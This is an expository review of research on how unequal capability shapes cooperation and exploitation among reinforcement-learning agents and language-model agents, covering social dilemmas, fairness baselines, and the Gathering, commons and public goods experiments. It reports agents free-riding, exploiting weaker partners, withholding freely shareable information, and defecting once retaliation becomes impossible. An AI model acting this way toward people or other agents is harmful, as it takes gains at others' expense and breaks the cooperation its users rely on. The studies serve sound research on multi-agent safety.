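# How Unequal Capability Changes Exploitation and Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

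## Social dilemmas between unequal agents and how exploitation is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning rule makes the actions that led to high reward more likely in future. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents share the environment. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) describes the goal as finding the best decision policy for each agent. Most research gives the agents equal abilities. Fewer studies examine agents with partly conflicting interests where one has a larger neural network, a stronger action, better information or a working model of how the other learns. The stronger agent may use its advantage to take more, or the two may still cooperate. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some game theory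 and careful measurement.

### Several learners in one environment

The standard formal model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and Michael Littman brought into reinforcement learning in 1994. It consists of a set of states (such as all possible arrangements of players and apples on a grid), a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. An agent often observes only part of the state, and its policy turns what it observes into probabilities over its actions. Its long-term payoff is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by g^t, where the discount factor g lies between 0 and 1.

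A single learner in a fixed environment has an optimal policy, but according to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), a Markov game has no single optimal policy because each agent's best response, the policy that earns it the most reward, depends on what the others do. One can compute a best response by freezing the other agents and running ordinary single-agent learning against them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives pseudo-code for this procedure. Experiments more often let all the agents learn at once. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve roughly as it does. In independent learning, each agent has its own policy and reward, and is called a naive learner because it updates as if the others were a fixed part of the environment.

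*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses agents that learn independently. Each has a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of every action from the current observation. Training moves the estimate for an action slightly towards the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the best next action. This update has no term for the other agent, so each agent experiences the other's learning only as ongoing changes in its environment.

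This drift removes most theoretical guarantees. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) notes that the relationship between independent learning and equilibrium is much less clear in Markov games than in one-shot matrix games. It cites a 2023 proof by Foster and colleagues that meeting one natural standard of success for independent learners is computationally intractable in general. So when independently trained agents end up fighting over apples, the result shows what a particular learning rule produced under particular conditions, and fighting may not have been a best response.

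### Social dilemmas, in one move and in many

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use (the row agent's payoff comes first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

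Four letters name the outcomes. R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), S the "sucker" payoff to an agent that cooperates with a defector (0), and T the temptation payoff to an agent that defects against a cooperator (4). A matrix game is a social dilemma when it meets these inequalities:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
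3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at defecting.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. Chicken has only greed, because an agent facing a defector does better to cooperate. Stag Hunt has only fear, because nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, but an agent that cooperates alone does worse than if it had defected.

In a matrix game an agent cooperates by choosing a single action, but on a grid it has to learn a policy, and cooperation can come in degrees. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two disjoint sets of policies, one that counts as cooperation and one that counts as defection. The experimenter samples policies from both sets, plays them against each other for whole episodes and averages the returns into the four cells of a matrix. If the resulting R,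 P, S and T satisfy the social dilemma inequalities from some starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma. The experimenter labels policies using two thresholds on a measured behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at its rival, and policies that fall between the thresholds belong to neither set. Whether a game qualifies can therefore depend on where the experimenter sets the thresholds.

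This definition also assumes that both players receive the same R, P and so on, a limit that matters more when agents are unequal. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It gives each agent its own four values and requires the inequalities to hold for each agent separately. The dilemma is asymmetric if at least one of the values differs between two agents in some state.

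### Kinds of inequality between agents

Capability can mean several different things. The table sorts these meanings by what the stronger agent has and by the part of the Markov game where the agents differ.

| Asymmetry | What the stronger agent has | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|
| Skill or network size | A better policy, or a larger network to hold one | Policy |
| Actions | Moves that the other lacks, or moves with larger effects | Action sets, transition rule |
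| Payoffs | More reward for the same outcome | Reward function |
| Information | A wider view of the state, or private facts | Observation function |
| Compute | More training, or more calculation per decision | Outside the game |
| Learning ability | Faster learning, or a model of how the other agent learns | Outside the game |

The last column draws on *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025), which classifies differences between agents by the function that differs: what an agent observes, how its own state responds to the environment, how its actions affect everything else, what earns it reward, and which policy it follows. Compute and learning ability fit none of the five directly, because a Markov game contains no learning rule, and they show up only through the policies they produce. Demir and colleagues study differences in payoffs and actions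 and leave differences in learning ability to future work.

Payoffs differ from the other entries in the table because an agent that earns more per apple is not more capable in any ordinary sense. Its higher income can still look like the result of greater power, and some training methods treat it that way.

A formal difference between agents also need not favour any of them. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) proposes a strict test, under which two agents have the same structural type if swapping them, and relabelling states, actions and observations to match, leaves the value of every combination of policies unchanged. Agents can fail this test even when they share a single reward. Agents that pass it may still behave very differently, so two players with identical positions in the game can develop a wide gap in skill.

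Small advantages may also compound over repeated interactions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal with each other across organisations, lists unequal information and capability among its risk factors for this reason.

### A partner that may not notice

One way a capability gap can undermine cooperation is through retaliation, in which an agent lowers another's payoff for defecting. The calculation below is illustrative and does not describe an experiment.

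Two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma above, round after round. The weaker partner lacks reliable information about the other's moves. It cooperates until it notices a defection and then defects for ever, and it notices each defection with probability q. If the stronger agent always cooperates, it earns 3 + 3g + 3g² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − g). Let V be what it earns by always defecting. The first round brings 4. With probability q the partner notices, and every later round brings 1, a stream worth 1/(1 − g) from the next round on. With probability 1 − q the partner notices nothing, and the stronger agent faces the same prospect one round later. Hence

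V = 4 + g[q/(1 − g) + (1 − q)V].

Solving for V gives

V = [4(1 − g) + gq] / [(1 − g)(1 − g + gq)].

Defection fails to pay when V is no greater than 3/(1 − g). Multiplying both sides by (1 − g)(1 − g + gq) turns this condition into 4(1 − g) + gq ≤ 3(1 − g) + 3gq, and so

q ≥ (1 − g)/(2g).

Defecting only now and then does not get round the condition, since an unnoticed defection leaves the stronger agent exactly where it was before.

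At g = 0.5, the partner must notice at least half of all defections to deter defection. At g = 0.9, noticing about 6 percent is enough, because the stronger agent places more value on the future cooperation it would lose. Below g = 1/3, even a partner that notices every defection cannot deter it. A partner that never retaliates cannot deter defection at any discount factor, because the defector earns 4 instead of 3 in every round. The partner earns nothing.

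Deterring defection depends on how much the partner's retaliation hurts the stronger agent as well as on how often the partner notices. For general payoffs, the fraction of defections the partner must notice is (1 − g)(T − R) / [g(R − P)], where P is what the stronger agent still earns once its partner retaliates. Suppose the partner also lacks strong actions, so that its retaliation lowers the stronger agent's payoff only to 2.5 rather than to 1. At g = 0.9, the partner must then notice 22 percent of defections. The model assumes that the partner never mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, which favors the partner.

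The same example can separate the effect of a high level of capability shared by all agents from the effect of a gap between them. The payoffs are the original ones, g = 0.9, and both agents follow the partner's rule unless defecting earns more. If both notice half of all defections, neither gains by defecting, and each earns 30 over the whole game. If both notice only one defection in fifty, each gains by defecting against a trusting partner, so both defect and each earns 10. Both do worse than in the first case, but neither exploits the other. If one agent notices half of all defections and the other notices one in fifty, the first can defect with little chance of being noticed and earns about 35. The second earns about 1.5, far less than the 10 it would get if both defected from the start.

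Giving every agent a larger network therefore tests the effect of their shared level of capability. Testing the effect of a capability gap requires putting strong and weak agents in the same game and comparing the mixed group with all-strong and all-weak groups.

### Measuring what happens to a group

Reward is a good measure of whether training works for a single learner, but it can be misleading in a group, because agents that all get better at harvesting may deplete a shared resource and all end up with less reward. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced four measures for such cases in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, and later studies have adopted most of them.

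Collective return, which they also call efficiency, adds up the rewards of all agents and divides by the length of the episode. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual statistic for income inequality. With N agents whose total rewards are G₁ to G_N,

equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Gᵢ).

Two agents with returns of 30 and 10 score 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. If one agent takes everything, the score is 0.5 in a group of two but 1/12 in a group of twelve, so scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. The formula also stops giving meaningful values when fines push total rewards towards zero or below.

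Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, so a low value means that the group collected most of its rewards early. Peace, which applies to games where agents can temporarily remove each other from play, is the average number of agents still in play at each step.

None of these measures shows who did what to whom. Equality is 0.75 whether the stronger agent gets 30 and the weaker one 10, or the reverse. Demir and colleagues therefore report results separately for each type of agent.

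A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy for more than two players, so researchers draw a Schelling diagram instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows k, the number of other agents who cooperate. One curve, C(k), gives an agent's payoff for cooperating, and another, D(k), gives its payoff for defecting. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses these curves to extend the definition of a sequential social dilemma to N players. Universal cooperation must beat both universal defection and cooperating alone, so C(N − 1) must exceed D(0) and C(0). The defection curve must also lie above the cooperation curve when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both regions. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, C rises from 0 to 3 and D from 1 to 4. Defecting always gives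 an agent a higher payoff, whatever the other does, but both agents get more from mutual cooperation (3) than from mutual defection (1).

The two "choices" in such a diagram can also be two kinds of agent. Perolat and colleagues drew diagrams for fast and slow players, and for players with small networks (one hidden layer of five units) and larger ones (two layers of 32). At the left and right edges, all agents are of the same kind, so the edges show the effect of their shared capability level. The distance between the curves in the middle shows the advantage of being the stronger agent in a mixed group.

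### Unequal payoffs and unfair ones

Below, exploitation means using an advantage to take more than a stated fair baseline, at the other agent's expense. Whether an outcome counts as exploitation therefore depends largely on the baseline, as a simple sale shows. A seller owns an object worth 40 to it, and a buyer with 100 in cash values the object at 100. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both better off, and the total gain available from the deal, called the surplus, is 60. The seller's payoff is the price, and the buyer's payoff is the object's value to the buyer minus the price.

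| Price | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Equality | Seller's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 85 | 85 | 15 | 0.65 | 75% |

At a price of 70, the payoffs are far apart, but each side gains 30 over having no deal. At 50, the payoffs are equal, but the buyer takes five-sixths of the gain. The equality score would therefore wrongly rate the sale at 50 as the fairer one. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) scores negotiators in this kind of trade by their share of the surplus, and separately tracks how often they reach a deal.

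The price of 70 is also the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without a deal, here (price − 40) × (100 − price). *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) justifies it as the only solution in two-party bargaining that satisfies four conditions. Changing the units of one side's payoffs does not affect the outcome, parties in identical positions get identical results, no available gain is wasted, and removing options the parties would not have chosen makes no difference. The condition on units is valuable when agents are unequal because it rules out comparing their raw payoffs directly.

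In an example from Demir and colleagues, two prisoners face the usual choice to cooperate or defect, but the second has a prior conviction that adds five years to that prisoner's sentence in every outcome. If both cooperate, the first serves one year and the second six. If the second defects while the first cooperates, the first serves three years and the second five. The defector still serves longer, but the gap falls from five years to two. A method that compares raw payoffs, such as inequity aversion, which penalizes agents for earning less or more than others, would therefore rate the betrayal as fairer than mutual cooperation. Demir and colleagues instead rescale each agent's payoffs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Mutual cooperation then gives each prisoner 0.67, and the betrayal gives the victim 0 and the defector 1.

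A weaker partner can be exploited even when the deal leaves them better off than no deal. A buyer who pays 85 for something they value at 100 gains 15 and has good reason to accept. Extortion relies on this by making cooperation the other side's best option while keeping most of the gain. A test that looks only for absolute losses would miss it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the exploitation of private information differently, as an agent acting on facts that others lack, benefiting, and thereby causing a worse outcome for them or for the group. This definition also requires a baseline for judging whether the outcome is worse.

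Two studies of negotiating language models are titled *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. In one, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ask whether a more capable model enlarges the joint surplus or extracts an unfair share of it, though both can happen in the same deal. The other, a 2026 Princeton senior thesis, measures exploitation against the Nash bargaining solution in two of its games. In the third, where the parties fund shared projects, the baseline is Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party pays in proportion to the value it places on a little more of the shared good.

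Whether an outcome counts as exploitation can depend on the baseline. Suppose two agents divide 100, both get nothing if they fail to agree, and the second can use at most 30. The Nash solution gives them 70 and 30. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of its maximum possible payoff, gives about 77 and 23. If the first agent takes 77, it exploits the second by the Nash baseline but not by the Kalai–Smorodinsky baseline. The Nash baseline also takes as given whatever each side would have without a deal. If the seller in the earlier example finds another customer willing to pay 60, the "fair" price rises from 70 to 80. An agent strong enough to improve its own fallback, or ruin its partner's, will therefore seem to take no more than its fair share. A low exploitation score against this baseline is weak evidence of good treatment wherever the stronger agent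 can influence what each side would have without a deal.

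## Whether more capable agents defect more: Gathering, Wolfpack and public goods games

In 2017 Leibo and colleagues varied the size of agents' neural networks in two sequential social dilemmas. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Since 2025 researchers have studied a similar question in language models by comparing reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with models that answer directly.

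### Apples and prey

In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits take the other player out of the game for a set period. A hit brings no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Leibo and colleagues measure defection by how often an agent fires while both players are in the game.

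In Wolfpack, the two players are wolves chasing a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Capturing the prey alone counts as defection. Some agents cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

Each agent is an independent deep Q-network, by default with two hidden layers of 32 units. It sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and chooses among eight actions. In Gathering, agents trained for 40 million steps fired more when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Most of its settings that were social dilemmas had Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player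 facing an aggressive one gets no such time. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt payoffs, depending on the settings.

### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues then changed three properties of the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience (1,000,000 steps instead of 100,000) | Less | Less |
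| Larger network | More | Less |

The first result contrasts with the earlier calculation for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where patience protects cooperation because a patient agent has more to lose from retaliation. In Gathering, firing benefits an agent only later, once the rival is gone, so an impatient agent has little reason to learn it. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to fight, because no agent could collect them all. A larger store of experience gives an agent more examples of how the other behaves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this helps agents dodge the beam more than aim it, and that in Wolfpack it helps the wolves learn to hunt together.

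Leibo et al. (2017) explain the effect of network size by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to defect it has to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder to learn, because wolves hunting together must coordinate their movements and a wolf hunting alone does not have to. Extra capacity therefore favours the harder behaviour in each game. On this account, agents with small networks defect less in Gathering largely because they cannot learn to do it well.

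The explanation is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results, and it is based on two games and two network sizes. A direct test would vary how hard the beam is to aim without changing the payoffs.

The experiment also provides little evidence about unequal agents. Leibo and colleagues draw one curve for each network size and don't describe any game between a large network and a small one. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) make the same comparison in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, and report that larger networks were more aggressive at every level of apple scarcity. Both players' networks seem to have changed size together, so the result is about a shared level of capability. Perolat and colleagues mixed large and small networks, but in a different game.

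### Public goods games with language models

A public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. Each of N players receives e tokens and contributes some number c of them to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor α, which lies between 1 and N, and the players share it equally. Player i ends the round with

payoff = e − cᵢ + α(Σⱼ cⱼ)/N.

A contributed token adds α to the group's total but returns only α/N, less than one token, to the player who gave it. The group earns the most if everyone contributes fully, but each player earns more by free-riding, or contributing nothing.

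In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions to a pool were multiplied by 1.6. If all seven share one pool, a contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to its giver. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two institutions, each with its own pool. Members of one could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other, with each token buying a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and no one is fined, and 40 if no one contributes. The prompts set out the rules without telling the agents to cooperate or to maximise their own earnings.

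| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Share of free-riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
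| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Free-riders here are agents that gave 5 tokens or fewer. In a simple average over the models, conventional models contributed 77 percent and reasoning models 48 percent. The result is sometimes summarised as 90 percent against 40, but only Llama-3.3-70B gave more than 90 percent. Human players in the 2006 experiment used as the template gave 18.3 tokens on average.

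The gap is still large, but "free-riding" describes only some of the reasoning models. Contributions by o1-mini collapsed over time, while o3-mini at low and medium effort settled at contributing about half its tokens. o3-mini also contributed more at higher effort, the opposite of what the main result would suggest. That comparison is weak because o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview each had a single run, while the other models had five.

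The agents using o3-mini at high effort contributed a fair amount but still earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed anything. Without punishment, their contributions would have given them about 47.5 tokens each a round, so punishment must account for the 10.6 tokens by which they fell short of that. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, one from the punisher and three from the target, so these agents spent between two and three tokens each on punishment a round on average.

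*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a simpler, one-round game in which four players each keep or contribute 100 points and the pool doubles. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its reasoning version in 2. DeepSeek's conventional model contributed in only 23, and its reasoning model in none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little, contributing in 99 trials without extended thinking and 93 with it.

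Two models from one company can differ in much besides reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed in 33 percent of trials, down from 96 percent. This is better evidence that deliberation itself matters, though the content of the steps may also have affected the result. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps, and one such list ended with a step about ensuring self-interest.

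They then mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups that played for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners. For example, if a group has two of each and only the GPT-4o agents contribute, the doubled pool gives each agent 100 points, so the GPT-4o agents finish the round with 100 points and the o1 agents with 200. Over the ten rounds, GPT-4o's contributions fell and o1's rose somewhat. By the end, less than half of the members in groups with two of each were contributing.

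If equal contributions are the fair baseline, o1 exploited its partners. But keeping one's points takes no skill, and GPT-4o could have done the same at any time. The results from the mixed groups are therefore evidence about unequal willingness to contribute more than about unequal capability.

### Results with newer models

Later studies do not show a uniform decline in cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten cooperation games, including three public goods games. Turning on reasoning barely changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8 percent without reasoning, 39.3 percent with it) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5 and 26.5 percent). DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its conventional one (36.6 percent versus 31.0 percent). Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model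 in the seven-agent experiment, had a cooperation rate of only 19.9 percent.

A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than whether it was classed as a reasoning model. Rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. However, Affonso classes GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, two of the least cooperative models, as non-thinking, although OpenAI sells both as reasoning models. The most advanced models also played only against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and played each pairing only once. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93 percent of rounds after its partner cooperated and in under 5 percent after a defection, so its average depends heavily on which strategies it played against.

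Most of the games had a known last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate against defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. A model that stops cooperating when retaliation becomes impossible may also treat a partner badly if that partner is never able to retaliate.

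de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, likewise found conditional cooperation. Over 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners, some generous and some extortionate, the choices of the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 depended mainly on how the partner played and on the reputation that the prompt gave it. The same study included a game in which cooperating is always the better choice for the individual too. The reasoning models almost always cooperated there, and older conventional models did so less reliably. Some of what looks like generosity or selfishness in the older models may therefore be a poor grasp of the payoffs.

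Newer models cooperate much less in a single round. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model tested except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the nine moved steadily from full defection to full cooperation when the prompt described the partner as increasingly similar to them.

### Whether the explanation from Gathering and Wolfpack fits

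In a public goods game, an agent contributes or free-rides by choosing a number, and both are equally easy to carry out, so the 2017 explanation does not apply directly. A looser version might apply if the choices differ in how much reasoning an agent needs to see that they would increase its payoff.

In a one-shot game, a short calculation shows that free-riding gives a player the higher payoff. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models give by default, and reasoning could then override that default. In a repeated game, the benefit of cooperating may be harder to work out because it depends on how others will respond over many rounds. Reasoning should then reduce giving in one-shot games and support conditional cooperation in repeated ones.

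The one-shot results and those of de Melo and colleagues fit this pattern. So does a small comparison in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), which used a four-player Stag Hunt, a game where nobody gains by betraying cooperators. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview behaved identically, never cooperating without communication and always cooperating once each player could send a one-word message.

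The 15-round public goods game fits less well, because the reasoning models gave less even though it was repeated. This is possibly because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation or retaliate against a particular agent in later rounds.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, provide stronger evidence against the looser version. They ran seven models through four games of up to 500 rounds, and told the agents that another round was very likely and that they should aim for long-term reward. Letting agents see more of the history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations, and removing explicit reasoning often made the decline smaller. Reasoning therefore often made cooperation less stable, although it should have helped in repeated games like these.

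The content of the models' reasoning seems to have mattered more than whether they reasoned at all. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. Because 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. However, the effect carried over to games with different rules and action labels.

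Neither version of the explanation covers failures to help when helping is free. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information cost nothing, and the copies were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible output and the weaker o3-mini 50 percent, but across eight models general capability barely correlated with output (r = 0.16). When software answered all requests automatically, o3 rose to 95 percent, which points to withheld information as the main problem. When software instead made all the requests, o3-mini fell from 50 to 17 percent, though the change should only have helped. That condition may measure how well a model copes with many requests as well as its willingness to answer them.

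## A commons in which one agent has power over the rest

In Gathering, Wolfpack and the public goods games, every agent had the same actions. In 2017 Perolat and colleagues ran an experiment in which only one agent out of twelve could remove others from play. The agents shared a commons, a resource that everyone can harvest and nobody owns, so this agent's advantage affected both its rivals and the resource.

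### The apple commons

Twelve agents move around a grid collecting apples. How fast an apple grows back depends on how many other apples lie within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

An empty spot takes ten steps on average to regrow an apple in a dense patch, and up to a hundred in a thinned one. A bare patch stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets. A single spot can therefore yield about a hundred apples in an episode, about ten, or none, depending on how many apples the agents leave around it.

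As in Gathering, the agents are independent deep Q-networks, and hitting another agent with the beam brings no reward. Here one hit removes an agent from the game for 25 steps, and chasing and aiming take time that the attacker could spend collecting apples. Later studies call a version of this game Harvest, and one of them gives the agents unequal beams.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally, but in a group of twelve, learning at first made everyone worse off. For about 900 episodes the agents were clumsy and the apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half of what they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500 they began to fire a beam that temporarily removed other agents from the game, first over the last apples and later over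 plentiful ones too. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its starting level because some agents were out of the game at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

### One agent with a beam

Perolat and colleagues then let only one of the twelve agents fire. That agent learned to hold a small territory, knock out intruders and harvest slowly enough for the apples to grow back. It collected more apples per episode than the others, who stripped most of the rest of the map.

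The beam made restraint more rewarding by letting an agent defend a territory. On open ground, when an agent leaves an apple so that more can grow around it, another agent usually eats it, but inside a defended territory the agent collects the later apples itself. Perolat and colleagues compare this to private ownership, which gives an owner a reason to protect future harvests. The agent's reward had no term for sustainability or the welfare of the other eleven agents.

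The beam holder exploited the other eleven agents if the fair baseline is an equal share of what the whole map could sustainably yield, because it took more than they did and kept them out of good areas. The case for exploitation is much weaker if the baseline is what the eleven would have collected with no beam in the game, because groups without a beam also tended to exhaust their apples.

The Schelling diagram for this experiment compares agents that fire with agents that do not. Late in training, in groups where more than five agents do not fire, replacing a firing agent with a non-firing one lowers the returns of the non-firing agents. The unarmed agents were therefore better off beside an armed agent than beside another unarmed one, presumably because an armed agent keeps to a small area and temporarily removes some of the competition. The same replacement raises the returns of the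 remaining armed agents, so they benefit from having unarmed neighbours.

Measured against the second baseline, the beam holder probably did the others little harm on average, and their own overharvesting explains much of the gap. The beam holder managed the apples in its territory well but did nothing to protect those the other agents depended on. A direct test would compare what the same eleven agents collect with and without the beam holder.

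The diagram also shows why this arrangement might not last if agents could choose whether to be armed. An agent does better by firing, whatever the others do, so all twelve would fire, even though the group collects the most when seven do not. In comments published by NIPS (2017), a reviewer thought the peak looked closer to six non-firing agents and asked how many runs were averaged in the paper's training curves.

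Besides the diagrams for speed and network size, Perolat and colleagues drew one for agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, but they discuss only the beam diagrams in their text.

### When equal agents become unequal

In another set of runs, all twelve agents could fire, and walls divided all but one of the maps into four regions. Three maps had identical apples and differed only in how easy the regions were to defend. One had a single entrance to each region, one had two extra entrances, and one had no interior walls. A fourth map had single entrances and one richer region, where the apples were closer together and so grew back faster.

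Rewards were more unequal on the maps with single entrances. The agent that first learned to keep others out of a region could take most of the rewards for a long time, even though it had the same abilities as the other agents.

To see whether an early lead lasted, Perolat and colleagues picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. Its lead faded on the single-entrance map with equal regions, but on the map with the richer region, the others never caught up. Learning first brought no such advantage on the maps with more entrances or no walls.

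An agent picked for its early success will tend to fall back somewhat by chance alone, so the lasting lead on the fourth map is more informative. It suggests that a small head start in learning can become a lasting advantage if it secures the agent a better position. Comparing the agents' abilities before training would not have revealed this inequality.

### Language models as bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one language-model agent power over three others. The four share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an ordinary agent may take up to $30. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses for good. Each agent's payoff for the round is

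payoff = (amount taken)/3 + (amount remaining)/4.

An agent that takes a dollar therefore gains only 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of a dollar in that round, while each of the other three loses 1/4 of a dollar. If each of the four takes $15, the pool refills completely and each earns $20 a round.

Borah compared a game between equals with three games in which one agent had extra power. The same model normally played all four roles, so the dominant agent had more power but no more skill. The table combines results from eleven models, each with five runs per game.

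| Dominant agent | Its powers | Runs lasting 12 rounds (of 55) | Mean equality of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52 | 1.00 |
| Boss | Moves last, after seeing what the others took; same $30 limit | 36 | 0.95 |
| King | Moves last; no limit | 15 | 0.85 |
| King who announces the pool's size | As above, and the others see only the announced figure | 7 | 0.71 |

The decline is large, but the 55 runs provide less evidence than 55 independent runs would, because Borah used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Several models gave identical results in all five runs.

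The equality score also understates the damage. With GPT-5, equality fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 when a king was added, but the group's total payoff fell from $925 to $185. The king and the other three agents, whom Borah calls peasants, all ended up with much less.

A king usually has good reason to hold back. Suppose the peasants take $12 each, which leaves $84. If the king takes all of it, it earns $28 and the game ends. If it takes only $24, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. The king earns 8 + 15 = $23 in every round that it takes $24 and the peasants take $12 each, so by the second round it has earned more than $28.

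In one run, a GPT-4o-mini king took $72 of the $78 available and earned $25.50. Agents using the same model averaged about $258 each in the game between equals. Judged against an equal share, the king exploited the peasants by taking far more at their expense, but it also lost most of what it could have earned.

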